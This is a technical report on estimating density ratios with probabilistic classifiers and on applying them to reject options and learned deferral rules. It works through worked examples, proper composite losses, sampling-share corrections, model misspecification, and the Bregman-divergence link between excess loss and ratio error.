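# Density-ratio estimation by probabilistic classification, and its use in learned deferral rules

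## What density ratios and deferral rules are

The density ratio of two probability distributions P and Q is the function r(x) = p(x)/q(x), where p and q are their densities. It measures how much more likely an input x is under P than under Q. Statisticians use it to correct for a sample that differs from the population of interest, to detect outliers and to compare two samples. A deferral rule decides, for each input, whether to use a trained model's answer or pass the input to an expert. The expert may be a radiologist, or a larger model that costs more to run.

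A classifier trained to tell samples of P from samples of Q also yields an estimate of the density ratio r. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) uses this technique to train deferral rules. P is the data reweighted so that the model does well on it, Q is the data reweighted so that the expert does well on it, and the rule defers to the expert where r is low. How accurate the classifier has to be depends on how r is used. Some calculations need the value of r at every input, while others need only the ranking of inputs by r.

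### The ratio, and why dividing two estimates works badly

Suppose a hospital trains a diagnostic model on its own patients, and a new hospital whose patients are older wants to use it. Let Q be the distribution of patients at the training hospital and P the distribution at the new one. If the only input is age, in three bands, the density ratio for each band can be calculated from the proportion of each hospital's patients in that band.

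| Age band | q (training hospital) | p (new hospital) | r = p/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 40 to 64 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 65 and over | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 |

Multiplying q by r gives back p, so the ratios work as weights. If each of the oldest patients is counted three times and each of the youngest a fifth of a time, the training hospital's records match the age mix of the new hospital. Squaring the ratios gives 0.04, 1 and 9, which keeps the age bands in the same order. The squares would therefore work just as well for flagging the patients least typical of the new hospital. But they would be wrong as weights, because patients of 65 and over would make up about 85% of the reweighted records instead of the true share of 60%.

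Nobody can tabulate the distribution of X-ray images this way. The obvious substitute is to estimate each density from its own sample and divide. A common choice is the kernel density estimate, which places a small bump of probability on every data point and adds them up. Menon and Ong (2016), in *Linking losses for density ratio and class-probability estimation*, point out that this approach suffers from the curse of dimensionality. For example, dividing each of ten measurements into ten ranges makes ten billion cells, and a million patients would leave at least 99.99% of them empty.

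Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori warn in their 2010 review, *Density Ratio Estimation*, that dividing by an estimated quantity can magnify the error in it. Where q(x) is 0.5, an estimate that is too low by 0.005 raises the ratio by about 1%. Where q(x) is 0.01, the same error doubles the ratio. Estimating both densities also means solving a harder problem than necessary, since p and q determine r but r does not determine p and q.

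A classifier can estimate the density ratio r without estimating either density. If we pool equal numbers of patients from the two hospitals, 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%, of those aged 65 and over come from the new hospital. The odds are therefore three to one, which makes the density ratio 3, so a classifier that predicts the 75% accurately also gives us r. If the sample sizes are unequal, the odds need a correction factor.

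### Class probabilities and the losses that recover them

Each pooled patient has a label y, which is +1 if they come from the new hospital and −1 if they come from the training hospital. The probability that y = +1 given the input x is η(x). Class-probability estimation means learning η itself, not just which label is more likely.

Most classifiers estimate η(x) in two steps. A scorer s first gives each input x a real number, which may be negative or larger than one. The classifier then applies the inverse of a link Ψ, an invertible function from probabilities to scores, to get the estimate Ψ⁻¹(s(x)). In logistic regression the link is the log-odds, Ψ(u) = log(u/(1 − u)), and its inverse turns a score v into the probability 1/(1 + e^(−v)).

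The training loss has to pull the scores to the right place. Logistic loss charges log(1 + e^(−yv)) for a score v when the label turns out to be y. At an input where the true probability is η, the expected loss is

η · log(1 + e^(−v)) + (1 − η) · log(1 + e^v).

The derivative of the expected log loss with respect to v is 1/(1 + e^(−v)) − η. It increases with v and is zero exactly when the predicted probability equals η, so the loss has a single minimum there. For patients aged 65 and over, with η = 0.75, the best score is log 3, about 1.10. Predicting 0.75 gives an average loss of 0.56, compared with 0.61 for predicting 0.6 and 0.65 for predicting 0.9.

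A loss is proper if the true probability minimises its expected value, and strictly proper if no other probability does. Reid and Williamson (2009) develop the theory of these losses in *Composite Binary Losses*, and call a proper loss combined with a link a composite loss. Logistic loss is a strictly proper composite loss that combines the log-odds link with log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the label that occurred.

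Zero-one loss, which is one for a wrong label and zero for a right one, is proper but not strictly proper. At η = 0.75, the predictions 0.51 and 0.99 have the same expected loss because both lead to the label +1, which is wrong a quarter of the time. In Reid and Williamson's representation, every proper loss that is zero for perfect predictions is a weighted mixture of threshold losses, each of which depends only on whether the prediction falls on the correct side of some cut-off between 0 and 1. Log loss puts weight on every cut-off, but zero-one loss puts all its weight on one half, so predictions on the same side of one half have the same expected loss.

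A classifier that outputs only labels therefore cannot serve as a density-ratio estimator. With equal samples, the label +1 means only that r is above one. A patient three times as typical of the new hospital gets the same label as a patient three hundred times as typical. The labels separate patients above the cut-off from those below it, but they don't rank the patients on either side.

Calibration is a property of a classifier's predictions, not of the loss used to train it. Predictions are calibrated if 75% of the inputs given a predicted probability of 0.75 have the label +1, and likewise for every other probability. Training on a strictly proper loss favours calibration but does not guarantee it when the data are finite and the family of scorers is restricted. Calibrated predictions can also give a poor estimate of the density ratio. If half the patients in the pooled sample are labelled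 +1, a classifier that predicts 0.5 for every patient is perfectly calibrated, but it estimates the ratio as one everywhere, even where the two densities differ.

### Rejection and Chow's rule

Rejection means declining to predict, with no account of who handles the input afterwards. Take a trained model h that stays fixed, so that the rule for declining is learned on top of it; researchers call this the post-hoc setting. Let d(x) = 1 if the rule rejects x and d(x) = 0 if the model predicts. With a task loss ℓ and a cost c for each rejection, the aim is to choose d so as to minimise

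E[(1 − d(X)) · ℓ(Y, h(X))] + c · P[d(X) = 1],

where Y is now the label the model has to predict, such as a diagnosis. Write L_h(x) for the model's expected loss at x, averaged over the labels that x might have. An input x then contributes L_h(x) if the model predicts and c if it does not. Since the rule can choose freely at each input, without affecting any other, the best overall rule takes the cheaper option everywhere:

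reject x when L_h(x) ≥ c.

This is Chow's rule, after C.-K. Chow. At equality the two options cost the same and either will do.

For zero-one loss, the expected loss of a model that picks the likeliest label is 1 minus the probability of that label. The rule therefore rejects when 1 minus the top class probability is at least the rejection cost c. With two classes and c = 0.2, it rejects when the probability of the positive class lies between 0.2 and 0.8. With two classes and c above one half, it never rejects, because the likelier label is wrong at most half the time. Soen, Husain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection via Learning Density Ratios*, state the general rule correctly but print the two-class case with the inequality reversed, as |2η(x) − 1| ≥ 1 − c. As printed, the formula would reject the clearest inputs. The correct condition is |2η(x) − 1| ≤ 1 − 2c.

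With log loss, Chow's rule reacts to both the uncertainty of the label and the model's own error. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (Soen, 2025) splits the expected log loss into the entropy of the label, which no model can remove, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's probabilities to the true ones. If the true probability is again 0.75 and the model predicts 0.9, the expected loss is 0.65, of which 0.56 comes from the uncertainty of the label and 0.09 from the model's overconfidence. At c = 0.6, Chow's rule rejects this input, but it would accept it if the model predicted 0.75.

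Chow's rule uses the true probabilities, but a model has only estimates of them. In his lecture slides, Dietterich (2021) describes two options, which are to calibrate the estimates and apply the rule to them, or to learn the rejection function directly. For the second, he cites Vladimir Vapnik's advice to "not solve a more general problem as an intermediate step", which is also the argument against estimating two densities to get one ratio. The rejection function can be learned directly because the rule depends only on which side of a threshold the probability falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with c = 0.2, where once the positive class is known to have a probability above 0.8, it doesn't matter whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues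 (2021) also note that confidence scores only need to fall on the correct side of the threshold, and that ranking the inputs accurately is often enough.

However, a ranking does not determine the threshold. Applying a stated cost of 0.2 requires either probabilities that are accurate near 0.2 and 0.8 or labelled data for choosing the threshold.

### Deferral

Deferral passes the input to a specified expert, human or model, and counts that expert's errors. Rejected inputs cost a flat c. A deferred input costs c plus whatever the expert gets wrong, so the objective gains a term:

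E[(1 − d(X)) · ℓ(Y, h(X)) + d(X) · ℓ(Y, g(X))] + c · P[d(X) = 1],

where g(x) is the expert's prediction. The derivation runs as before. At each input the choice is between L_h(x) and L_g(x) + c, with L_g(x) the expert's expected loss, and the best rule is

defer x when L_h(x) − L_g(x) ≥ c.

If the expert is equally good on every input, L_g is a constant and the deferral rule is equivalent to rejection with a higher cost. The two rules differ when the expert's skill varies. Suppose the model misreads blurry scans 30% of the time and a specialist misreads them 28% of the time, because the images do not show enough. On another type of scan, the model errs 15% of the time and the specialist 2%. A rejection rule with c = 0.2 declines the blurry scans and keeps the others. A deferral rule with c = 0.05 keeps the blurry scans, where the specialist's error rate is only two percentage points lower,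 and defers the others, where it is thirteen points lower.

The rule is also harder to apply in practice than rejection, because it depends on the expert's expected loss at x. Once someone has asked the expert about x, the expert has already done the work, and Soen and colleagues observe in the 2026 paper that one might then just use the expert's answer. A usable rule therefore has to predict from the input alone where the expert will do better.

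Coverage is the share of inputs on which the model predicts for itself. It rises with c, and people often know the coverage they want better than they know c. A clinic whose specialists can read 200 of every 1,000 scans needs a coverage of 80%. It can rank the scans in a validation set by the expert's estimated advantage and set the threshold so that the top fifth go to the specialists. The rule then depends only on the order of the scores, so any increasing transformation of them would send the same scans to the specialists.

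### Origins

The two lines of work developed separately for decades. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the reject option to a 1957 paper by Chow, who analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. Madras and colleagues added an expert to the training process in 2018, under the name "learning to defer", and Mozannar and Sontag used the objective above in 2020.

Sugiyama and colleagues credit Qin (1998), Cheng and Chu (2004) and Bickel and colleagues (2007) with the classification approach to density-ratio estimation. Qin, and later Cheng and Chu, worked on density estimation when the form of the ratio is known. In 2009, Bickel and colleagues used logistic regression to adapt a model to inputs distributed differently from its training data. This work lacked an account of how good the resulting ratio is when the classifier is imperfect, which Menon and Ong supplied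 in 2016 for essentially every strictly proper composite loss.

In 2024, Soen and colleagues brought together research on density ratios and rejection by recasting rejection as a threshold on a density ratio. The 2026 work extended this idea to deferral and trained the deferral rule with a class-probability loss.

All of these uses start by converting a classifier's probabilities into a ratio, which is exact only under certain conditions. The report then covers the choice of training loss and the checks on the estimate, which matter most when the two samples barely overlap. Reweighting depends most heavily on the ratio's values. Rejection often needs less information about the ratio, whether the ratio is used to flag unfamiliar inputs or to compare the data with a distribution the model handles well. Deferral adds the expert's losses to that comparison, and the learned rule must then improve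 on much simpler ones, such as deferring whenever the model's top probability is low, by enough to justify the extra work.

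## Turning a trained classifier into a density-ratio estimate

The method needs a sample from P, a sample from Q and a classifier that outputs probabilities. It has five steps.

1. Pool the two samples and note π, the share of pooled examples that came from P.
2. Label each example +1 if it came from P and −1 if it came from Q.
3. Fit a probabilistic classifier to the labels. Its output η̂(x) estimates η(x), the probability that x came from P.
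4. Take the odds, η̂(x)/(1 − η̂(x)).
5. Multiply the odds by (1 − π)/π to get the estimate r̂(x).

Zellinger (2024), in *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation*, writes out this procedure for equal shares, where the factor in the last step is one.

### Why the odds give the ratio

An example picked at random from the pool comes from P with probability π, so inputs in the pool have density m(x) = πp(x) + (1 − π)q(x). By Bayes' rule,

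η(x) = πp(x)/m(x) and 1 − η(x) = (1 − π)q(x)/m(x).

Dividing η(x) by 1 − η(x) cancels m(x), so nobody has to estimate it:

η(x)/(1 − η(x)) = r(x) · π/(1 − π).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − π)/π leaves r(x) alone on the right. The conversion also runs backwards. Solving for η gives

η(x) = πr(x)/(πr(x) + 1 − π),

which rises from 0 towards 1 as r(x) rises from 0 to infinity, so each ratio corresponds to exactly one probability. Knowing η exactly is therefore the same as knowing r exactly. With estimates the two can differ a good deal, because a small error in a probability near one is a large error in the odds. If π is 0.25, raising η̂ from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles r̂ from about 300 to about 600.

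On the log scale, the correction subtracts log(π/(1 − π)) from the log-odds. Drawing more examples from Q lowers the log-odds by the same amount at every x. Epidemiologists rely on this in case-control studies, where they recruit patients with a disease and healthy controls in whatever numbers are convenient. They usually fit a logistic regression to the recruited sample and then adjust only the intercept, as *Local case-control sampling* (Fithian and Hastie, 2013) describes.

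### An example with the right model

Let P be the normal distribution N(1, 1), with mean 1 and variance 1, and let Q be N(0, 1). Then

log r(x) = −(x − 1)²/2 + x²/2 = x − 1/2.

The squared terms cancel because the variances are equal. Logistic regression models the log-odds as a straight line a + bx, which is the right form here whatever the sample sizes. With 100 examples from P and 300 from Q, π is 0.25, the correction factor is 3, and the true log-odds are x − 1/2 − log 3, or about x − 1.60. A perfectly fitted classifier would give these results:

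| x | True r(x) | Classifier's probability | Odds | Odds × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.22 | 0.069 | 0.074 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.168 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 0.355 | 0.55 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 4.48 | 0.599 | 1.49 | 4.48 |
| 3 | 12.2 | 0.802 | 4.06 | 12.2 |

The pool holds three times as many examples from Q as from P, so the classifier's probability at x = 1 is below one half even though that input is more typical of P than of Q.

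A classifier fitted to only 400 examples will not match these figures exactly. The standard large-sample formula gives a standard error for log r̂ of about 0.07 at x = 1 and 0.32 at x = 3, so an estimate of the ratio at x = 3 will typically fall between 9 and 17. Only about nine of the 400 examples should lie above 2.5, so the estimate at x = 3 is mostly an extrapolation of the line.

### What has to hold for the estimate to be right

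Q must have probability wherever P does. Suppose P is uniform between 0 and 2 and Q is uniform between 0 and 1. The ratio is 1/2 between 0 and 1. Between 1 and 2, every pooled example comes from P, so the true odds are infinite, and no weighting of the Q sample can represent that half of P. Q can have probability where P has none, because the ratio there is zero.

Hines and Miles (2026), in *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman–Riesz regression*, warn that this condition is strong and often unlikely to hold when there are many input variables. Even when it holds for the distributions, it can fail in the data if a region with many examples from P has hardly any from Q. A later section covers such poor overlap. Some proofs also require a bounded ratio, but the ratio in the Gaussian example, e^(x − 1/2), grows without limit. *Hellinger Decision Trees for Density Ratio Estimation*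 (2026) derives guarantees for tree-based estimates when the ratio and its reciprocal can both be unbounded.

The examples should also be independent draws. If a hospital supplies twenty scans of each patient, 1,000 scans cover only 50 people. A flexible classifier may learn to recognise those people and give their scans a probability near one, which makes the estimated ratio very large. A validation set won't reveal the problem if it contains other scans of the same patients.

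The share π has to match the data as weighted in training. Many software packages can give both classes equal total weight, which makes π effectively one half. Someone who uses this option on the 100 and 300 examples but still multiplies by three gets 4.95 at x = 1 instead of 1.65. That error is the same factor at every x. The error is worse if the chance of entering the sample depends on x. Fithian and Hastie's derivation still holds in that case, but the shift in the log-odds varies with x. If the training hospital sends all its scans of older patients and a tenth of its scans of younger ones, the ratio for younger patients comes out ten times too high relative to the ratio for older ones.

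The loss must be strictly proper, because a loss that isn't, such as zero-one loss, can leave the probability undetermined. The conversion must use the loss's own link. For example, AdaBoost minimizes exponential loss, e^(−yv), whose inverse link is 1/(1 + e^(−2v)), so with equal sample sizes the ratio is e^(2s(x)). Treating the score as if it came from logistic regression gives e^(s(x)), which is the square root of the ratio, or 1.28 instead of 1.65 at x = 1. Losses also differ in which ratios they estimate most accurately, as the next section explains.

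### When the model has the wrong shape

So far the model class has contained the true answer. Now keep Q as N(0, 1) and give P a variance of 2.25, so that P is N(1, 2.25). The squared terms no longer cancel, and

log r(x) ≈ −0.63 + 0.44x + 0.28x².

This curve falls until x = −0.8 and rises afterwards, because P is wider than Q and produces more of the extreme values on both sides. A logistic regression on x alone can only fit a straight line. The next table compares the true ratio with the regression's estimate from unlimited data, corrected for sampling shares.

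| x | True r(x) | Linear fit, one P example to three from Q | Linear fit, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.7 | 0.081 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 25 | 6.2 | 4.8 |

The fit gets the ordering wrong as well as the values. The linear model ranks an input of −3 far below an input of 1, although −3 is more typical of P. More data would not help, but adding x² as a second input to the regression would, because the model would then have the right form again.

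The two fitted columns also differ from each other, although both include the correction. The correction is exact for the true log-odds, but a misspecified model can't match them at every input, and the sampling shares affect which inputs it fits better. Fithian and Hastie explain that logistic regression puts the most weight on inputs whose probability is near one half, where a change in the log-odds changes the probability most. Changing the shares changes which inputs those are. They note that when the model is wrong, the corrected fit generally has a different limit for every sampling ratio.

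In their invented example, half the population eats oatmeal and one person in ten has a family history of a rare disease. Oatmeal raises the log-odds of disease by 3 for people with a family history and lowers them by 5 for everyone else. The regression has no interaction term, so it estimates a single effect of oatmeal for everyone. When the model is fitted to the whole population, the estimated effect is +1.4, because only people with a family history have an appreciable risk. The estimate changes to −0.83 when the model is fitted to equal numbers of patients and controls. If P is the distribution of patients and Q that of controls, the estimated ratio therefore rises with oatmeal in the first fit and falls in the second.

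### Training that stops early, and small samples

*Hellinger Decision Trees for Density Ratio Estimation* splits the error of an estimate into three parts. Approximation error comes from a model class that lacks the right answer, estimation error from limited data, and optimisation error from training that does not reach the minimum of the loss.

Optimisation error can bias the estimated ratio when the two samples differ in size. Awaya, Xu and Ma (2025), in *Two-sample Comparison through Additive Tree Models for Density Ratios*, point out that AdaBoost typically starts from a probability of one half for every input. It then takes small steps and stops before fully minimising the loss, so the final estimate stays fairly close to the starting value. If P supplies 100 examples and Q supplies 900, a probability of one half corresponds to a ratio of nine. The natural starting point would be a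 ratio of one, which means the distributions do not differ.

Awaya and colleagues tested this on N(0, 1) and N(1, 2.25), with 1,000 examples split between them, from 500 and 500 to 100 and 900. The unequal splits biased the estimated ratios upwards. They fixed the model at 100 small trees to isolate this effect, and they say the effect is weaker when cross-validation chooses the number of trees, though it may still matter. In one two-dimensional test with that tuning, moving from 5,000 examples per side to 9,000 and 1,000 raised AdaBoost's mean squared error in the log ratio from 0.043 to 0.107. The error of their own gradient boosting method, which starts from a ratio of one, rose from 0.025 to 0.049. Some of the increase for both methods must come from having only 1,000 examples on one side.

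The simplest remedy is to weight the examples before training instead of correcting the odds afterwards. Menon and Ong divide the loss on examples from P by π and the loss on examples from Q by 1 − π. In the running example, this gives examples from P a weight of 4 and examples from Q a weight of 4/3. The two classes then count equally, so the odds estimate the ratio directly. Hines and Miles use the same weights, and Awaya and colleagues show that exponential loss with these weights is identical to the loss they propose. Weighting does not correct a model with the wrong functional form. It only replaces the fit for the actual class shares with the fit for equal shares.

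The amount of data needed depends on the problem. In one experiment, *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) estimates ratios with a logistic regression of the right form and rescales them to average one. The average absolute error was 0.121 with 250 examples per side, 0.117 with 1,000 and 0.041 with 4,000. The largest true ratio was 4.07, while the largest estimates were 6.16, 6.47 and 4.47 respectively, so even with the right model and 1,000 examples per side, the largest estimate exceeded the largest true ratio by more than half.

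### Value, scale and ordering

Whether such errors matter depends on how the ratio is used. Menon and Ong distinguish reweighting, which needs the ratios up to a constant factor, from applications that need only their ordering. Some other uses need the actual values.

One of these is the local false discovery rate, the probability that a particular finding is false when researchers test many hypotheses at once. *Estimating the local false discovery rate under an unknown symmetric null* (2026) covers test statistics that are symmetric about zero when there is no real effect. If f is the density of all the statistics, f(−w)/f(w) is a conservative estimate of that probability for a statistic of size w. The method estimates this ratio with a logistic regression that predicts each statistic's sign from its absolute value. The estimate must be accurate if it is reported as a probability, because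 0.05 and 0.15 lead to different conclusions. Correcting for sampling shares would be a mistake here because the ratio compares one density at two points, rather than two densities that each integrate to one, and the raw odds of a negative sign already equal f(−w)/f(w).

The ratio's values also matter when it enters a sum. Shi, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift*, estimate how well a model performs in a population that has no reliable labels. They average a predicted outcome over that population, then add the prediction errors from a labelled source, weighted by the density ratio. Suppose the average prediction is 0.60 and the weighted errors should contribute −0.05, for a total of 0.55. If the ratios are three times too large, the total becomes 0.45. The remaining error is an average of the ratio's error multiplied by the outcome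 model's error, so a poor ratio does little damage where the outcome model is accurate. Shi and colleagues fit one classifier for each labelled source, and apply a classifier only to examples it was not trained on.

Other uses need the ratio only up to a constant factor. Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to build sets of possible labels that contain the true one with a stated probability. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) adapts it to new input distributions by weighting the past errors by the density ratio. In the version in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the weights are proportional to the ratio and sum to one, so a constant factor cancels. A constant factor also doesn't change the result of training a model on a weighted loss, unless the objective includes a fixed penalty on the size of the model's coefficients. In that case, tripling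 all the weights has the same effect as cutting the penalty to a third.

A missing constant can often be recovered. As Hines and Miles note, the density ratio must average one under Q, because q(x)r(x) = p(x) and p integrates to one. In the running example, the uncorrected odds average one third over Q, so dividing by that average restores the factor of three. In a small sample, the average can be noisy if a few large ratios dominate it. Rescaling also cannot correct the shape of an estimate, so the linear fits to the unequal-variance example would still be far too low at x = 3.

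The least demanding uses, such as flagging the inputs most typical of P, need only the ordering. The accidental square root from using the wrong link would not matter there, because it preserves the ordering. Some classifiers are still not good enough for these uses, since the wrong model in the oatmeal example also reversed the ordering.

### What a threshold can absorb

Suppose someone forgets to multiply the odds by three and wants to flag the tenth of Q that is most typical of P. The right cut-off is 2.19 on the true ratio and 0.73 on the uncorrected odds. Both cut-offs flag every x above 1.28, so the error doesn't change which points are flagged if the threshold is chosen on the scores themselves. Similarly, in ordinary classification, *Discriminative classification with generative features* gives a rule that assigns an example to class 1 when the ratio of class shares times the density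 ratio is at least one, so different class shares only move the threshold on the density ratio.

The protection disappears if the threshold is fixed in advance. The rule "flag x when r(x) is at least 1" should flag every input above 0.5, which is 31% of Q. It flags only inputs above 1.6, or 5.5% of Q, when applied to the uncorrected odds.

If a rule adds another quantity to the ratio, tuning the threshold may not correct for a constant factor in the estimated ratios. Say a rule flags an input when r(x) + b(x) is large, where b(x) is a penalty that varies between inputs. An input with r = 1 and b = 1.5 scores 2.5, and one with r = 2 and b = 0 scores 2. If the estimated ratios are three times too large, the scores become 4.5 and 6. This reverses the order of the two inputs, and no threshold can restore it. Adding b(x) to log r(x) would avoid the problem, because the factor of three would add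 log 3 to every score, and tuning the threshold can correct for that.

### More than two distributions

The method extends to any number of distributions. Yu, Jin and Ermon (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Multi-distribution Density Ratio Estimation*, pool samples from k distributions with densities p₁ to p_k and train one classifier to predict which distribution each example came from. Let πᵢ be the share of examples from distribution i and ηᵢ(x) the probability that x came from it. Taking the last distribution as the reference, Bayes' rule gives

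rᵢ(x) = pᵢ(x)/p_k(x) = (π_k/πᵢ) · ηᵢ(x)/η_k(x),

and the conversion back is

ηᵢ(x) = πᵢrᵢ(x)/(π₁r₁(x) + … + π_k r_k(x)),

where r_k(x) = 1. With two distributions these are the earlier formulas.

Suppose we add 100 examples from N(2, 1) to the 100 from P and 300 from Q. At x = 1, the classifier's probabilities should be 0.292 for P, 0.531 for Q and 0.177 for the new distribution. The probability for P has dropped from 0.355, but the density ratio of P to Q, 3 × 0.292/0.531, is still 1.65.

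The k − 1 ratios to the reference determine the ratio between any other pair, since pᵢ/pⱼ = rᵢ/rⱼ. For five distributions, four ratios determine all ten pairwise ratios. Training a separate classifier for each pair would take more work and could give inconsistent answers, such as ratios of 2 for A to B, 3 for B to C and 5 rather than 6 for A to C. However, each distribution has its own share, so a mistake in the shares no longer multiplies every ratio by the same factor and can change which distribution an input seems most typical of.

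Yu and colleagues tested several losses on five Gaussians with different means and the same covariance, which makes every log ratio linear. The mean absolute error of multi-class logistic regression over all ten pairs rose from 0.044 in two dimensions to 0.098 in fifty. An untrained model's error was above 1.7 throughout.

In practical tests, the best method depended on how the estimates were used. One task was to pick out images of a given kind from a mixture, which depends only on the ordering of the estimates. Multi-class logistic regression ranked a random correct image above a random wrong one about 85% of the time, compared with 78% for a loss built from the log-sum-exp function. Another task was to estimate the rewards of decision policies from data that a different policy had generated, which uses the ratios as weights in a sum. The log-sum-exp loss had the lowest error on this task,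 52 against 62 for logistic regression, but the difference could be noise because the figures are averages over three runs with a spread of about 9 to 13.

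## Choosing the loss the classifier is trained on

Because the odds magnify small errors in probabilities near one, it seems a classifier could have a low loss and still estimate the density ratio badly. With equal sample sizes, for example, predicting 0.990 when the true probability is 0.995 gives a ratio of 99 instead of 199.

Menon and Ong prove that, for essentially every strictly proper composite loss, reducing a classifier's expected loss also reduces the error in its estimated density ratio. The classifier's excess loss (its expected loss minus the lowest possible) equals a measure of the gap between the estimated ratio and the true one. This measure depends on the loss, so the choice of loss determines which errors in the ratio are penalized most.

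### Excess loss as an error in the ratio

The proof needs one definition. For a convex function f, the Bregman divergence B_f(a, b) is the gap at a between f and its tangent line at b:

B_f(a, b) = f(a) − f(b) − f′(b)(a − b).

It is never negative, and it is zero when a = b. With f(u) = u² it is the squared difference (a − b)².

The excess loss of a proper loss is a divergence of this kind. Let −f(u) be the lowest expected loss when the true probability is u. For a fixed prediction η̂, the expected loss is η times the loss on the label +1 plus 1 − η times the loss on the label −1, so it is linear in η. This line touches the curve −f at η = η̂, where the prediction is right, and never goes below it, so it is a tangent. The excess loss at an input is the gap between the line and the curve, which is B_f(η, η̂). For log loss, f(u) = u log u + (1 − u) log(1 − u), and B_f is the Kullback–Leibler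 divergence between the true and predicted probabilities.

Menon and Ong then rewrite this divergence in terms of ratios. With equal samples, η = r/(1 + r) and η̂ = r̂/(1 + r̂). A Bregman divergence is also an integral,

B_f(η, η̂) = ∫ (η − z) · f″(z) dz, from z = η̂ to z = η.

Substituting z = u/(1 + u) makes dz equal to du/(1 + u)² and turns η − z into (r − u)/((1 + r)(1 + u)). Collecting the factors gives

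(1 + r) · B_f(η, η̂) = ∫ (r − u) · f″(u/(1 + u))/(1 + u)³ du, from u = r̂ to u = r.

The right-hand side has the same form as the original integral, but with a different second derivative. Differentiating φ(z) = (1 + z) · f(z/(1 + z)) twice produces exactly that second derivative, so

(1 + r) · B_f(η, η̂) = B_φ(r, r̂).

It remains to average over inputs. The pool has density (p + q)/2, which equals q(1 + r)/2. Averaging over the pool is therefore the same as multiplying by (1 + r)/2 and averaging over Q:

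excess loss = ½ E_Q[(1 + r) · B_f(η, η̂)] = ½ E_Q[B_φ(r, r̂)].

At the input with r = 199 and r̂ = 99, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities is only 0.0015. Multiplying by 1 + r, which is 200, gives a divergence of 0.31 between the ratios. Half the squared error in the ratio is 5,000. A low logistic loss guarantees a small divergence between the ratios, but the squared error can still be large.

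The average is over Q because the factor 1 + r accounts for P. Menon and Ong note that this suits reweighting, where the weighted examples come from Q.

### KLIEP and LSIF are classifiers too

The result also covers two well-known methods that were designed to estimate density ratios, not to classify. Sugiyama and colleagues introduced the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) in 2008. It fits a positive function s so that s(x)q(x) is a density as close as possible to p(x). To do this, it minimises the average of −log s over P while holding the average of s over Q at one. Least-squares importance fitting (LSIF), which Kanamori and colleagues published in 2009, minimises the average of ½(s − r)² over Q. This doesn't require knowing r, because the average of s · r over Q equals the average of s over P. Expanding the square therefore gives the average of ½s² over Q, minus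 the average of s over P, plus a constant.

Read as classification losses, they work as follows for a score v.

| Method | Loss on an example from P | Loss on an example from Q | Expected loss at x, divided by q(x)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLIEP | −log v | v | v − r log v |
| LSIF | −v | ½v² | ½v² − rv |

Setting the derivative of the last column to zero gives v = r in both rows. Menon and Ong conclude that both losses are strictly proper composite, with the link u/(1 − u). The score is then the ratio and needs no conversion.

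The choice of link makes no difference to a scorer flexible enough to represent any function, but it matters a great deal to a simple one. When P is N(1, 1) and Q is N(0, 1), logistic regression with a straight-line score can represent the density ratio e^(x − 1/2) exactly, but LSIF with the same kind of score has to approximate that curve by a line. With unlimited data, the best line is 1 + x. At x = 3 it gives 4 instead of 12.2, and at x = −2 it gives −1, although a density ratio can't be negative. Kanamori and colleagues replace negative estimates with zero. LSIF with a linear score does have the advantage of a closed-form solution, so it needs no iterative training.

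KLIEP and LSIF are the two ends of a family of power losses indexed by α between 0 and 1. Losses with α above 1 may resist outliers better, but they are not convex with this link. Menon and Ong give a different link that makes them convex. According to *BSO* (2026), a method for training language models on human preferences uses a divergence that lies between KLIEP and LSIF in this family.

### What finite samples change

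The equation between excess loss and ratio error applies to the expected loss. Training lowers the average loss on the training examples, and a flexible model can do that without learning the ratio. With LSIF, a model that outputs 1,000 on every P example and zero on every Q example has a training loss of −1,000, and larger outputs on the P examples would lower it further. *Bounds on Lp Errors in Density Ratio Estimation via f-Divergence Loss Functions* (Kitazawa, 2024) gives a similar example with samples that share no points. The usual remedy is to stop training once the loss on held-out data stops improving.

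Kitazawa's bounds assume that remedy and a limit on how steeply the estimate can change. They hold for every loss in a family, so switching to another loss in the family does not avoid them. In the lower bound on root-mean-square error, the leading term grows as e^(K/2), where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. Raising K from 2 to 8 multiplies that term by about twenty. In Kitazawa's five-dimensional experiments, with K between 1 and 14, the root-mean-square error rose steeply with K, while the mean absolute error rose much more slowly.

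Menon and Ong gave no rate at which the error shrinks with more data, as a reviewer of their ICML paper pointed out. Later results fill part of the gap. *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation* (2020) gives an error bound that assumes the true ratio never exceeds some maximum. *Adaptive learning of density ratios in RKHS* (2023) derives error rates for a large class of kernel methods. It shows that the rate is the best possible for square loss but leaves open whether this is true for other losses.

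### Which ratios each loss favours

With unlimited data and a model that can represent the truth, every strictly proper loss recovers the same ratio. In practice some error remains, and the loss influences where it falls. Menon and Ong make this precise by splitting the divergence into errors at individual thresholds:

B_φ(r, r̂) = ∫ w(ρ) · |r − ρ| dρ, over all thresholds ρ between r and r̂.

At each threshold ρ, the estimated ratio is penalized if it and the true ratio are on opposite sides of ρ. The penalty is the distance from ρ to the true ratio, multiplied by a weight w(ρ) = φ″(ρ). The weight function depends on the loss through φ.

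| Loss | Weight w(ρ) | Cost of estimating 1 when r = 2 | Cost of estimating 100 when r = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 8/(1 + ρ)³ | 0.33 | 0.020 |
| Itakura–Saito | 1/ρ² | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Logistic | 1/(ρ(1 + ρ)) | 0.17 | 0.30 |
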